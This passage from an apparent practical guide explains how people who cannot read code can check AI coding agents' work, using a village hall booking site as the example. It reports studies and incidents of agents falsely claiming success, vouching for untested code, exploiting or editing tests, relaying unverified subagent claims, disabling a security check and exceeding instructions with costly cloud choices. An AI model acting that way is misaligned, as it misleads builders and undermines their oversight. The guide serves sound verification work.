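If the nine contradicted reports had fallen at random among the 61, the chance of finding none among the 21 admissions would be only about 1.6%. The runs aren't fully independent, since the same five models produced them all, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck. A builder can reasonably believe "this part doesn't work" more readily than "done". Reports of failure can still be wrong, though, as when Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that his data couldn't be recovered.

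The nine contradictions are reports that clashed with what the agent had done or seen; failing on the new cases wasn't enough to count. Six of the nine came from tasks that started from scratch, and in four of those the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both examples, although the final file differed from every version it had run. Matching the revision on the CI page is meant to catch this.

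When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests from the agents, exploitation fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary, solvable tasks. Giving them read-only access restored that performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from using other exploits. A sensible compromise is for a builder to state the whole rule, show the agent one or two examples, and keep a few more scenarios on paper or in a file the agent can't open.

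Suppose the hall's rule is "No two bookings may overlap, and cancelling a booking frees its time", and the agent's only example has two customers who both want 2 to 4 pm. The builder could hold back these:

| Hidden scenario | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| A has 2 to 4 pm, and B asks for 3 to 5 pm | Refused |
| A has 2 to 4 pm, and B asks for 4 to 6 pm | Accepted |
| A cancels 2 to 4 pm, and B asks for it | Accepted |
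| A has 2 to 4 pm, and B tries to move a 6 to 8 pm booking to 3 to 5 pm | Refused |

All four follow from the stated rule, so if any of them fails, the agent didn't implement the rule. A site that compares only starting times would pass the example but fail the first and last. The builder can try all four by hand in the development copy once the agent says it has finished.

Once the builder reports that a hidden scenario failed, the agent can write code for that case alone. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten attempts to add features in AgentSWE, the feedback identified a requirement that the program broke, and the final version still broke it on the new cases. After a repair, the builder should try a different scenario of the same kind, such as 1 to 3 pm against A's 2 to 4 pm. The used scenarios can go into the automated tests, which CI will run after every later change.

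## Using a second AI to check the first

A transcript can show that an agent never opened a file or never ran the final version of its code. A builder who can't read code will struggle to spot this, but another AI model can read every entry. Working in a separate session, the second model receives the first agent's work report and records, and looks for claims that the records don't support.

The second AI can be the same model as the first, but it needs to start without the first agent's conversation, and its only job should be to compare the first agent's claims with records. Asking the original agent "Are you sure?" meets neither condition.

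### Asking the same agent again

Models tend to be lenient when judging work they have just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write repairs to real software and rate whether each was correct. When repairs appeared in a new conversation, as if the user had supplied them, a correct repair would get a higher rating than an incorrect one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the repair later in the conversation where it had written it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the repair in the same reply.

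The ratings rose most for faulty repairs, where a builder most needs them to be low. The bias arose when the code appeared among the model's own earlier messages, so a new session with the same model should avoid most of the problem. Telling a model that it had written the code wasn't enough to cause the bias.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a smaller benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. A fresh session found 27% of the errors, while a second review in the original session found 23% and raised more false alarms. But a single review in the original session found 28%, so the fresh session had no proven advantage over asking once. All the arrangements missed more than 70% of the errors.

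Song originally reported that the fresh session beat every alternative. Song then rechecked the records and found that 92% of the findings in one run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Nobody had kept the models' raw replies, so Song couldn't confirm that the findings were genuine and dropped the run. With that run included, the fresh session would still have had a statistically significant lead over a single review.

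### More agents on the same job

An agent that coordinates subagents may appear to have built-in checking. Smyth and colleagues tested this on their long file reviews by requiring subagents in 600 runs and prohibiting them in another 600, with the same six models and five tasks.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
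| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Subagents improved the work and reduced the total number of misleading reports. But when files remained unread, the coordinating agent hardly ever disclosed this. The remaining gaps may have been smaller and easier to overlook, or the coordinator may have repeated what its subagents told it. On the second possibility, Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In either case, the subagents split the reading, and no one was assigned to compare the final report with the records.

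Claude Code has a built-in checker with a different limitation. The user sets a condition for finishing with the `/goal` command, and a separate model checks after each turn whether the agent has met it. According to Anthropic, this model can't run commands or read files itself, and has access only to what the agent has brought into the conversation. It can detect a failed test in the output, but may have no way to detect that the agent tested the wrong copy of the village hall's site.

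### How many false claims a checker catches

Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector from GPT-6 Astra. It picks out each checkable claim in a work report, compares it with the transcript up to that point, and gives a verdict with evidence and reasons. Its instructions are based on the kinds of error the researchers had already found, such as overstated success and results from the wrong revision. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

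The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports, and the researchers had already judged the claims by hand. Recall is the share of false or unsupported claims that a checker flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right.

| For every 100 false or unsupported claims | FaithDetector | Plain request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caught | 87 | 60 |
| Missed | 13 | 40 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 9 | 16 |
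| Recall | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 78.8% |

The published figures imply that about one claim in five was false or unsupported. Of the claims that the plain request didn't flag, about one in ten were still false or unsupported, compared with one in thirty for FaithDetector. So if a checker given the plain request finds nothing wrong with a claim, the builder should doubt it about half as much as before.

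FaithDetector flagged the report of "infinite scroll" on a list that had a "Load more" button, while the plain request turned up nothing clearly wrong with it. One of FaithDetector's false alarms involved a file that an installation command normally creates. The file was missing beforehand and the installation succeeded, but FaithDetector raised the alarm because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. A builder can settle that kind of objection by asking whether the file exists.

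The comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's procedure caused the difference, but a builder can easily check claims one by one too. Both checkers also had the full transcript. A checker given only the work report has nothing to compare it with and can judge only whether it sounds plausible.

The results may not carry over to builders who can't read code. The sessions came from developers working on public projects, who may ask for more tests and leave better records. The human judges also worked from the transcripts, and Yang and colleagues warn that their judgments may share errors with the detector. The 87% therefore measures agreement with people who read the transcripts carefully, and both they and the detector could miss a fault that left no trace there.

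### Judges that believe a confident ending

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of the system they were working on. In one example of what Advani calls false success, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

Agents from eight model families handled 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations and failed in 1,730 of them. They falsely claimed success in 616 of those failures (36%). When coding agents operating personal apps failed and reported either success or failure, they reported success 76% of the time.

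Five AI judges then read a sample of the customer-service conversations and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Given a real success and a false one, the best judge would find the false one more suspicious 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Giving that judge the full specification of the task didn't improve its score.

The judges gave credit for confident closing language. Among the failed conversations, they judged agents that admitted failure more suspicious than agents that falsely claimed success. Four of the five judges did at least slightly better when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and the best score came from one of those tests.

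A much simpler program that looked at words and word pairs scored about 83% on the same measure. Advani also reports that the program caught 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of conversations, against 13% for the best judge. That comparison is unfair because, going by the precision figures, false successes made up about 7% of the program's test set and 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge would have caught only about 22% of the false successes in its set by flagging a tenth of the conversations. The program also needs labelled examples from similar work, which a builder won't have.

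The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may well do better. But withholding the closing message takes only a moment, so it is still worth doing.

### Setting up the check

A builder can set up a second checker in five steps:

1. **Collect the records.** Make a copy of the transcript and delete the closing report from it. If the tool doesn't provide a transcript, use the full test output, the log entries and the database rows instead.
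2. **Start a new session.** Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests a subagent or the `/clear` command, which resets the conversation. A new session that the builder opens is simpler, because the first agent then can't choose what the checker sees.
3. **Supply the original requirements.** Use the builder's own wording, since the first agent's summary may have dropped one.
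4. **Ask for a verdict on each requirement, with the record behind it.** "Cannot tell" has to be an acceptable answer.
5. **Show it the closing report afterwards.** Ask which claims go further than the records, including numbers, revisions and explanations of faults.

A transcript can contain passwords and customers' details, so the builder should be careful about uploading it to another company's service. A new session in the same tool usually avoids the problem. For the fourth step, the builder could paste:

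> Check this work against my requirements. Don't change anything. For each requirement, answer "shown", "contradicted" or "cannot tell". Quote the record that supports each answer, and tell me where to find it and which revision and copy of the site it describes. The agent's own statements don't count as records. If you answer "cannot tell", suggest something I could try myself. Mention only problems that affect the requirements.

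The last sentence follows advice from Anthropic, which warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. The ban on changes keeps the checker from having to judge its own work.

For the hall's site, the reply might look like this:

| Requirement | Verdict | Record | What the builder does next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A booking survives a reload | Shown | The booking's row, read after a server restart | Repeats it with a new name |
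| A confirmation email arrives | Cannot tell | The test used a mock email service | Makes a booking and checks the inbox |
| No two customers can book the same slot | Contradicted | Two confirmed rows for Saturday at 2 pm | Sends both rows to the first agent |
| One customer cannot see another's bookings | Cannot tell | No step signs in as a second customer | Tries it with a friend's account |

The builder should then find the quoted line in the transcript for every verdict that matters. In Gao's tests, models sometimes misreported facts even when their verdicts were correct. If the line isn't there, the requirement is still unproven.

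A checking AI can also be wrong when it answers "cannot tell." In one of Gao's tests, a small model stated the facts correctly in 40 of 50 replies, but in eight of those it declined to give a verdict that the facts supported. The builder can ask the second AI what is missing, and a good answer is a specific check that nobody ran.

If the two AIs disagree, the builder should try the disputed feature instead of asking them to debate it. A "shown" verdict backed by a genuine record means the claim matches what the first agent's tools returned, but the live site may still not work.

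### Mistakes that two models share

A second model's check is less useful if both models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been with independent errors.

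Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases (0.08 × 0.08). At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 5% of cases, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. These numbers are only a rough guide, because choosing between answers is a different task from checking a work report.

It's unclear how much a model from another company would help. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. A different model is therefore likely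 to raise a few new points, though some may be wrong. It's worth using one if the builder already has access to it.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that AI judges may make the same mistakes because they read instructions too literally, don't know unstated conventions, or learned similar habits in training. Its data couldn't separate these causes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which AI-written tests repeated the error patterns of the model that wrote the code, while human errors were more varied.

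For a builder, the mistake two models are most likely to share is probably a misreading of the requirements. Both might read "no two customers can book the same slot" as banning only identical start times, and approve a site that accepts overlapping bookings. They might also take the log line "confirmation email sent" as proof that an email was sent. They are less likely to make the same counting error or both miss that a file was never opened, because the second model can check the transcript.

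Neither model can check for a rule that nobody wrote down. If the hall always closes on the first Sunday of the month, both may approve a calendar that offers those Sundays to customers. The person who keeps the paper diary would probably notice the mistake at once.

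## How much to check, and what these checks cannot show

Running every check after every change would soon take longer than building the site. To decide how much checking a change needs, a builder can ask whether anyone would notice a mistake before it did harm, and whether someone could undo it.

Al Hasan and Biswas used a similar scale to rate their 547 incidents from 1 to 5. Trivial style problems scored 1, and code that was merely hard to maintain scored 2. Silent damage, such as an agent disabling a security check to get past failing tests, scored 3. Severe failures that took a lot of work to repair scored 4, and immediate, irreversible harm scored 5. About 60% of the incidents scored 4 or 5, but this doesn't mean that most agent mistakes are severe, because people rarely report minor ones publicly.

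For a builder who can't read code, silent damage probably deserves a score higher than 3. One of the incidents that scored 5 was also silent. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud hosting for a development dataset, and the agent chose a database costing $375 a month, duplicated several other services, and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. The developer could have caught this on the hosting company's billing page, but not by trying out the application.

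Three levels are enough for most projects:

| Kind of change | Least evidence to accept | Sign that should stop acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmetic, such as a new button colour | The builder's own look at the page on a phone and a laptop | The agent also changed something unrelated to appearance |
| Stored data, such as a new box on the booking form | A backup from before the change, a fresh value that reaches the right table, and matching totals of old records before and after | A total that nobody can explain, or an old booking that has changed |
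| Money, personal data or deletion | All of the above, an outside record where one exists, attempts that the site should refuse, and a review of the access rules by someone who understands them | A requirement that is still unproved, or two artifacts that conflict |

How much to check depends on what the change affects, which may differ from what the builder asked for. Adding a phone number box to a form looks like a small change, but the box collects personal data. An agent may also go beyond the request, as in the settings file incident from the same study, where the developer had told the agent to leave the existing code alone. Even after a cosmetic change, it's worth asking which files the agent changed.

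Deletion needs extra checks beforehand. The agent should list what it will remove, including linked records, with a count that the builder can compare with their own estimate. Someone should also restore the backup to a separate copy of the site and look for a few known bookings, because until then "we have a backup" is only an assurance.

### How many cases to check

Some changes affect more records than a builder can look at. Suppose the agent copies ten years of the hall's paper diaries, 2,000 bookings in all, into the database. If a share f of them is wrong, a booking picked at random is right with probability 1 − f. The chance that k random picks are all right, so that the builder misses every fault, is:

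> P(miss every fault) = (1 − f)^k

If 10% of the bookings (200) are wrong, 10 checks have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of finding none of the errors. It takes 29 checks to bring that chance below 5%.

The formula treats the picks as independent, which is close enough when there are far more records than checks. If 4 of 40 bookings are wrong, checking 10 different ones would miss every error 30% of the time. With so few bookings, the builder might as well check them all.

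The picks have to be random. Once the agent has finished, the builder can number the bookings and use a random-number generator to choose which ones to check. Ten bookings from the first page won't do, because the agent may have read one volunteer's handwriting well and another's badly.

If the agent picks the bookings, the formula no longer applies, because it assumes that a wrong booking is as likely to be picked as a right one. An agent that offers only bookings it has already compared with the diary will show the builder no faults, whether it offers 10 or 1,000. Even with a mild bias, where wrong bookings are half as likely to be picked as right ones, 29 checks miss every fault 21% of the time instead of 5%. The builder can't correct for this without knowing how strong the bias is.

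The builder can use the same formula to find the largest share of faults, f, that would still let all k checks pass 5% of the time. This means solving (1 − f)^k = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives k × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/k. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Random checks, all clean | Chance of this if 10% are wrong | Chance of this if 1% are wrong | Rule of three: share that could still be wrong |
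| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 30% |
| 29 | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 55% | 5% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 5% | 1% |

For 10 checks the approximation is slightly too high, since the exact figure is 26%. The limit is the share of faults above which a clean run would have been surprising, not an estimate of the actual share.

After 60 clean checks, up to 5% of the diary bookings, or 100 of them, could still be wrong. That's tolerable for a record of old birthday parties, but one wrong date in a future booking could bring two wedding parties to the same venue at once. The builder should sample the past bookings and check every future one.

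If a check finds a fault, the rule of three no longer applies. The builder should ask what caused the fault, because correcting that one booking may leave similar faults in others. After the repair, the builder should draw a new sample, since reusing the old one would show only that the agent had corrected the bookings it knew about.

Random picks are good for estimating how much is wrong, but not especially good for finding rare faults, so a builder should also check the cases most likely to fail, such as smudged entries and parties that ended after midnight. Those checks don't count towards k, because the builder didn't choose them at random.

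### Why a demonstration can't prove that a site is secure

"Customers can book the hall" and "no customer can read another's bookings" need different kinds of evidence. One successful booking proves the first claim, at least for that moment. The second covers every possible way of requesting the data, so refused requests can't prove it, however many there are, although one leak would disprove it.

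Sampling doesn't solve this, because nobody has a complete list of possible requests to draw from. Even if a builder could draw 300 at random and the site refused them all, the rule of three would still allow a success rate of up to 1%. An attacker picks the requests most likely to work and needs only one to succeed.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that AI had written all the code. The site worked for its users, with agents posting, commenting and voting, but it exposed their data. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key to its database in the code that every visitor's browser downloads.

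Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, which lets a web page contact the database directly, using a public key that is meant to be in the page. Row level security, a set of database rules about which rows each visitor can read or change, is supposed to protect the data, but Moltbook had no such rules. Anyone with the key could read 1.5 million access tokens (passwords that let a program control an agent's account), 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages without signing in.

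The repair took several rounds. Wiz reported the hole at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and the Moltbook team had closed the first tables by 23:29. The team closed more tables at 00:13, but Wiz then found that strangers could still edit any post. After the team fixed that, Wiz found another open table with 29,631 email addresses. The last fix came at 01:00. Someone who repeated Wiz's first request at 23:30 would have found it blocked and might have concluded that the site was safe.

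Testing Moltbook's own pages with two accounts would probably have caught none of this, since Wiz doesn't suggest that the pages showed users each other's private data. The tester would have needed to bypass the pages and use the second account to request the first account's messages directly from the database. That would have exposed the messages, and the same request for other tables would have exposed the tokens and email addresses. The test would have caught the open editing only if the tester had also used the second account to try to change the first account's post, and the last email list only if someone had remembered that the table existed.

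A builder can't easily send such requests by hand, but the agent can write them as an automated test:

> In a practice database with the same access rules as the live one, make a booking as customer A and confirm that A can read it. Then query the database directly to try to read, change and delete that booking, first as customer B and then as a visitor who isn't signed in. Every attempt should fail, and A's booking should be unchanged afterwards. Do the same for every table that holds private data, and list all the tables, including any you didn't test.

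A has to read the booking first because an empty result for B could also mean that the test queried the wrong table. With the list of tables, the builder can ask about any that were left out, such as a mailing list.

Wiz's researcher Nagli told Fortune (2026) that the company had found Moltbook's flaw in many other vibe-coded applications. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that the security company UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in, and that more than half contained personal data.

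KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes a study by another security company, Crissy Field, of 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase. On a first visit without a login, 24,664 of them sent database records to the browser, and in 7,403 of those the records included email addresses. Not all of these were leaks, because some applications, such as public calendars, are supposed to send records to strangers, and some of the addresses were test data or public contacts. The projects came from a web archive that doesn't represent all Lovable applications, and Crissy Field sells security reviews. Still, the researchers found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, which nobody would publish on purpose.

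Simpler tests do catch some faults of this kind. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers. Some contained confidential data* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that many of those apps were harmless, but others displayed information such as a hospital's staff roster. Their builders could have noticed by opening the app's address in a private browser window without signing in. Testing with a second account can reveal a different fault, a missing check that the user owns the data. According to SQ Magazine, Lovable's own platform lacked this check in April 2026, so any signed-in user could fetch data from other people's projects with a few direct requests.

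The platforms' scanners also help. KIberblick explains that Lovable runs a quick scan at publication, which looks for missing access rules among other things, but the builder has to start the more thorough deep scan by hand. Supabase has a Security Advisor page that lists open tables. But a table can have an access rule that still lets everyone in, and Lovable warns that its scans don't guarantee security. A clean scan suggests little more than that the most common mistakes are absent.

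For personal data, someone who understands the access rules should read them. A rule that lets only a booking's owner read it covers every request for that table, including ones nobody thought to test, so reading the rule gives stronger evidence than any number of refused test requests, provided the live database enforces it and there is no other route to the data. Crissy Field, a company that sells reviews, sensibly recommends one before real customer data goes in and another after major changes.

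The builder can't count on the platform to take responsibility. Lovable disputes the public record of a 2025 flaw in sites built with its platform, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, according to the copy of the record in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025).

### When artifacts conflict or never arrive

Suppose the agent's database query shows one booking for Saturday at 2 pm, in the first customer's name, but the second customer has a confirmation email for the same slot. Both the query result and the email could be genuine. The site may send the email before it checks the slot. In that case the table is right, but the second customer will still turn up on Saturday. A conflict like this is a finding, and the work should not be accepted until someone can explain it.

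When the artifacts seem to conflict, it is often because they describe different things. When Yang and colleagues judged disputed claims, they used a later check only if it concerned the same target, conditions and state as the claim. A builder can likewise compare the artifacts' revision, environment and time. If the email predates the repair and the query came after it, they don't conflict, and a new trial will show whether the repair worked.

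If the artifacts do describe the same thing, their number doesn't matter. When the requirement is that double bookings can't happen, ten passing tests don't outweigh one real double booking. The builder should repeat the failing case personally and give more weight to records that the agent can't write. If it then passes, the fault may be intermittent, so the requirement is still unproved until someone explains the earlier failure.

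An agent may also be unable to supply an artifact, and the right response depends on the reason:

- If it lacks access, the builder can open the page or table and look. It would be a poor trade to give an agent the master key to the payment account for the sake of one screenshot.
- If the feature won't run, the requirement has failed, however good the reason.
- If no artifact could settle the question, as with "the site is secure", the builder needs a narrower requirement or an expert.
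- If the record no longer exists, someone has to repeat the action and keep the new record.

Some claims stay unsettled even after careful checking. Yang and colleagues couldn't resolve 56 of 395 disputed claims (14%) because the records didn't establish the state of the work at the time. A builder therefore needs a third verdict, "unproved", beside "accepted" and "failed". If an unproved claim involves money, personal data or deletion, the builder should treat it as failed until it is settled.

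### Trusting a report because it has attachments

Attachments might make a builder accept faulty work more readily, because a report with three screenshots and a table looks checked. There is little direct evidence on this. Neither Dissanayake and colleagues nor Fawzy and colleagues compared people who received an artifact with people who received only a statement.

The limited evidence gives some reason to worry. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the planted defects came with passing checks, and participants were usually confident about the defects they missed. But the experiment had no comparison group without passing checks, so it can't show how much of that confidence came from the checks. Fawzy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without training often couldn't reliably find errors in AI-written code, even after an explicit warning, and users rated such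 code as more secure than it was.

Fawzy and colleagues also asked their respondents what would make AI-generated code easier and safer to trust. The most prominent request was for reliable, correct results, and one respondent asked for "clear explanations of what the code does" along with automatic warnings. Warnings from a separate tool would help, but an explanation from the agent that wrote the code may make the code feel more trustworthy without making it more likely to work.

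Research is mixed on whether persuasive language sways AI graders. Yang and colleagues describe an assistant, trained in the SALMON project, that learned to append claims that its answers were helpful or perfect, until its developers added a principle against judging its own performance. In another experiment they cite, fixed replies that were only persuasive won less than 1% of comparisons before a GPT-4 judge, while replies structured to attack the judge won more often. People may react differently from both of these AI graders.

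The precautions take little effort. The builder can try the feature before opening the attachments, so that the agent's screenshots don't shape what they look for. They can also write beside each artifact the one requirement it supports, so that a screenshot of a successful booking doesn't make the privacy claim in the next paragraph seem better supported than it is.

### The hall's acceptance record

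A one-page record makes gaps harder to overlook. This one covers revision 9c03fa1 in the production copy. The site will hold customers' names and email addresses, so it belongs to the highest of the three levels.

| Requirement | Artifact | Who produced it | Result | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A booking survives a reload | Booking under a fresh name, found on a second device and in the bookings table | Builder | Name, date and time matched, and still did after a server restart | Accept |
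| A confirmation email arrives | The email, in a friend's inbox | Email service, after the friend's own booking | Arrived in two minutes with the right date | Accept |
| No two customers can book the same slot | Trial on two devices, and a CI run that also sends both requests together | Builder and CI service | The site refused the second customer each time, and the table held one booking | Accept |
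| The diary bookings are correct | Comparison with the paper diaries | Builder and committee secretary | 60 random past bookings and all 40 future ones matched | Accept, knowing that up to 5% of past bookings could be wrong |
| One customer cannot see another's bookings | A refusal on the friend's screen, and a quick scan with no warnings | Builder, friend and platform | Nobody has asked the database directly or read its access rules | Unproved |

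Four acceptances don't make up for the last row, and the builder can't settle it by trying the site a few more times. The hall committee has to choose:

1. **Wait.** The site stays closed until someone who understands database access rules has read them and run the direct test. This costs some money and perhaps a few weeks.
2. **Open with less.** The public calendar shows which slots are free, customers book by phone, and their names stay in the paper diary.
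3. **Open anyway.** The committee accepts the risk on behalf of customers who don't know about it.

The second option is the best interim choice for a village hall. The hall loses online booking for now, but a leak could then reveal little more than when the hall is busy. The names have to be removed from the live database, including those in the 2,000 old bookings. Removing them only from the page would repeat Moltbook's mistake, since its users' email addresses weren't meant to be public either. The builder should first back up the old bookings somewhere private, because removing the names deletes data, and afterward open the tables to confirm that the names are gone.

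If a reviewer later finds the access rules sound, the builder can add the reviewer's name and the test result to the last row and change the decision to "accept". That decision applies only to the revision and database rules the reviewer examined. For example, if the agent then adds a waiting list, the new table will need its own access rules.
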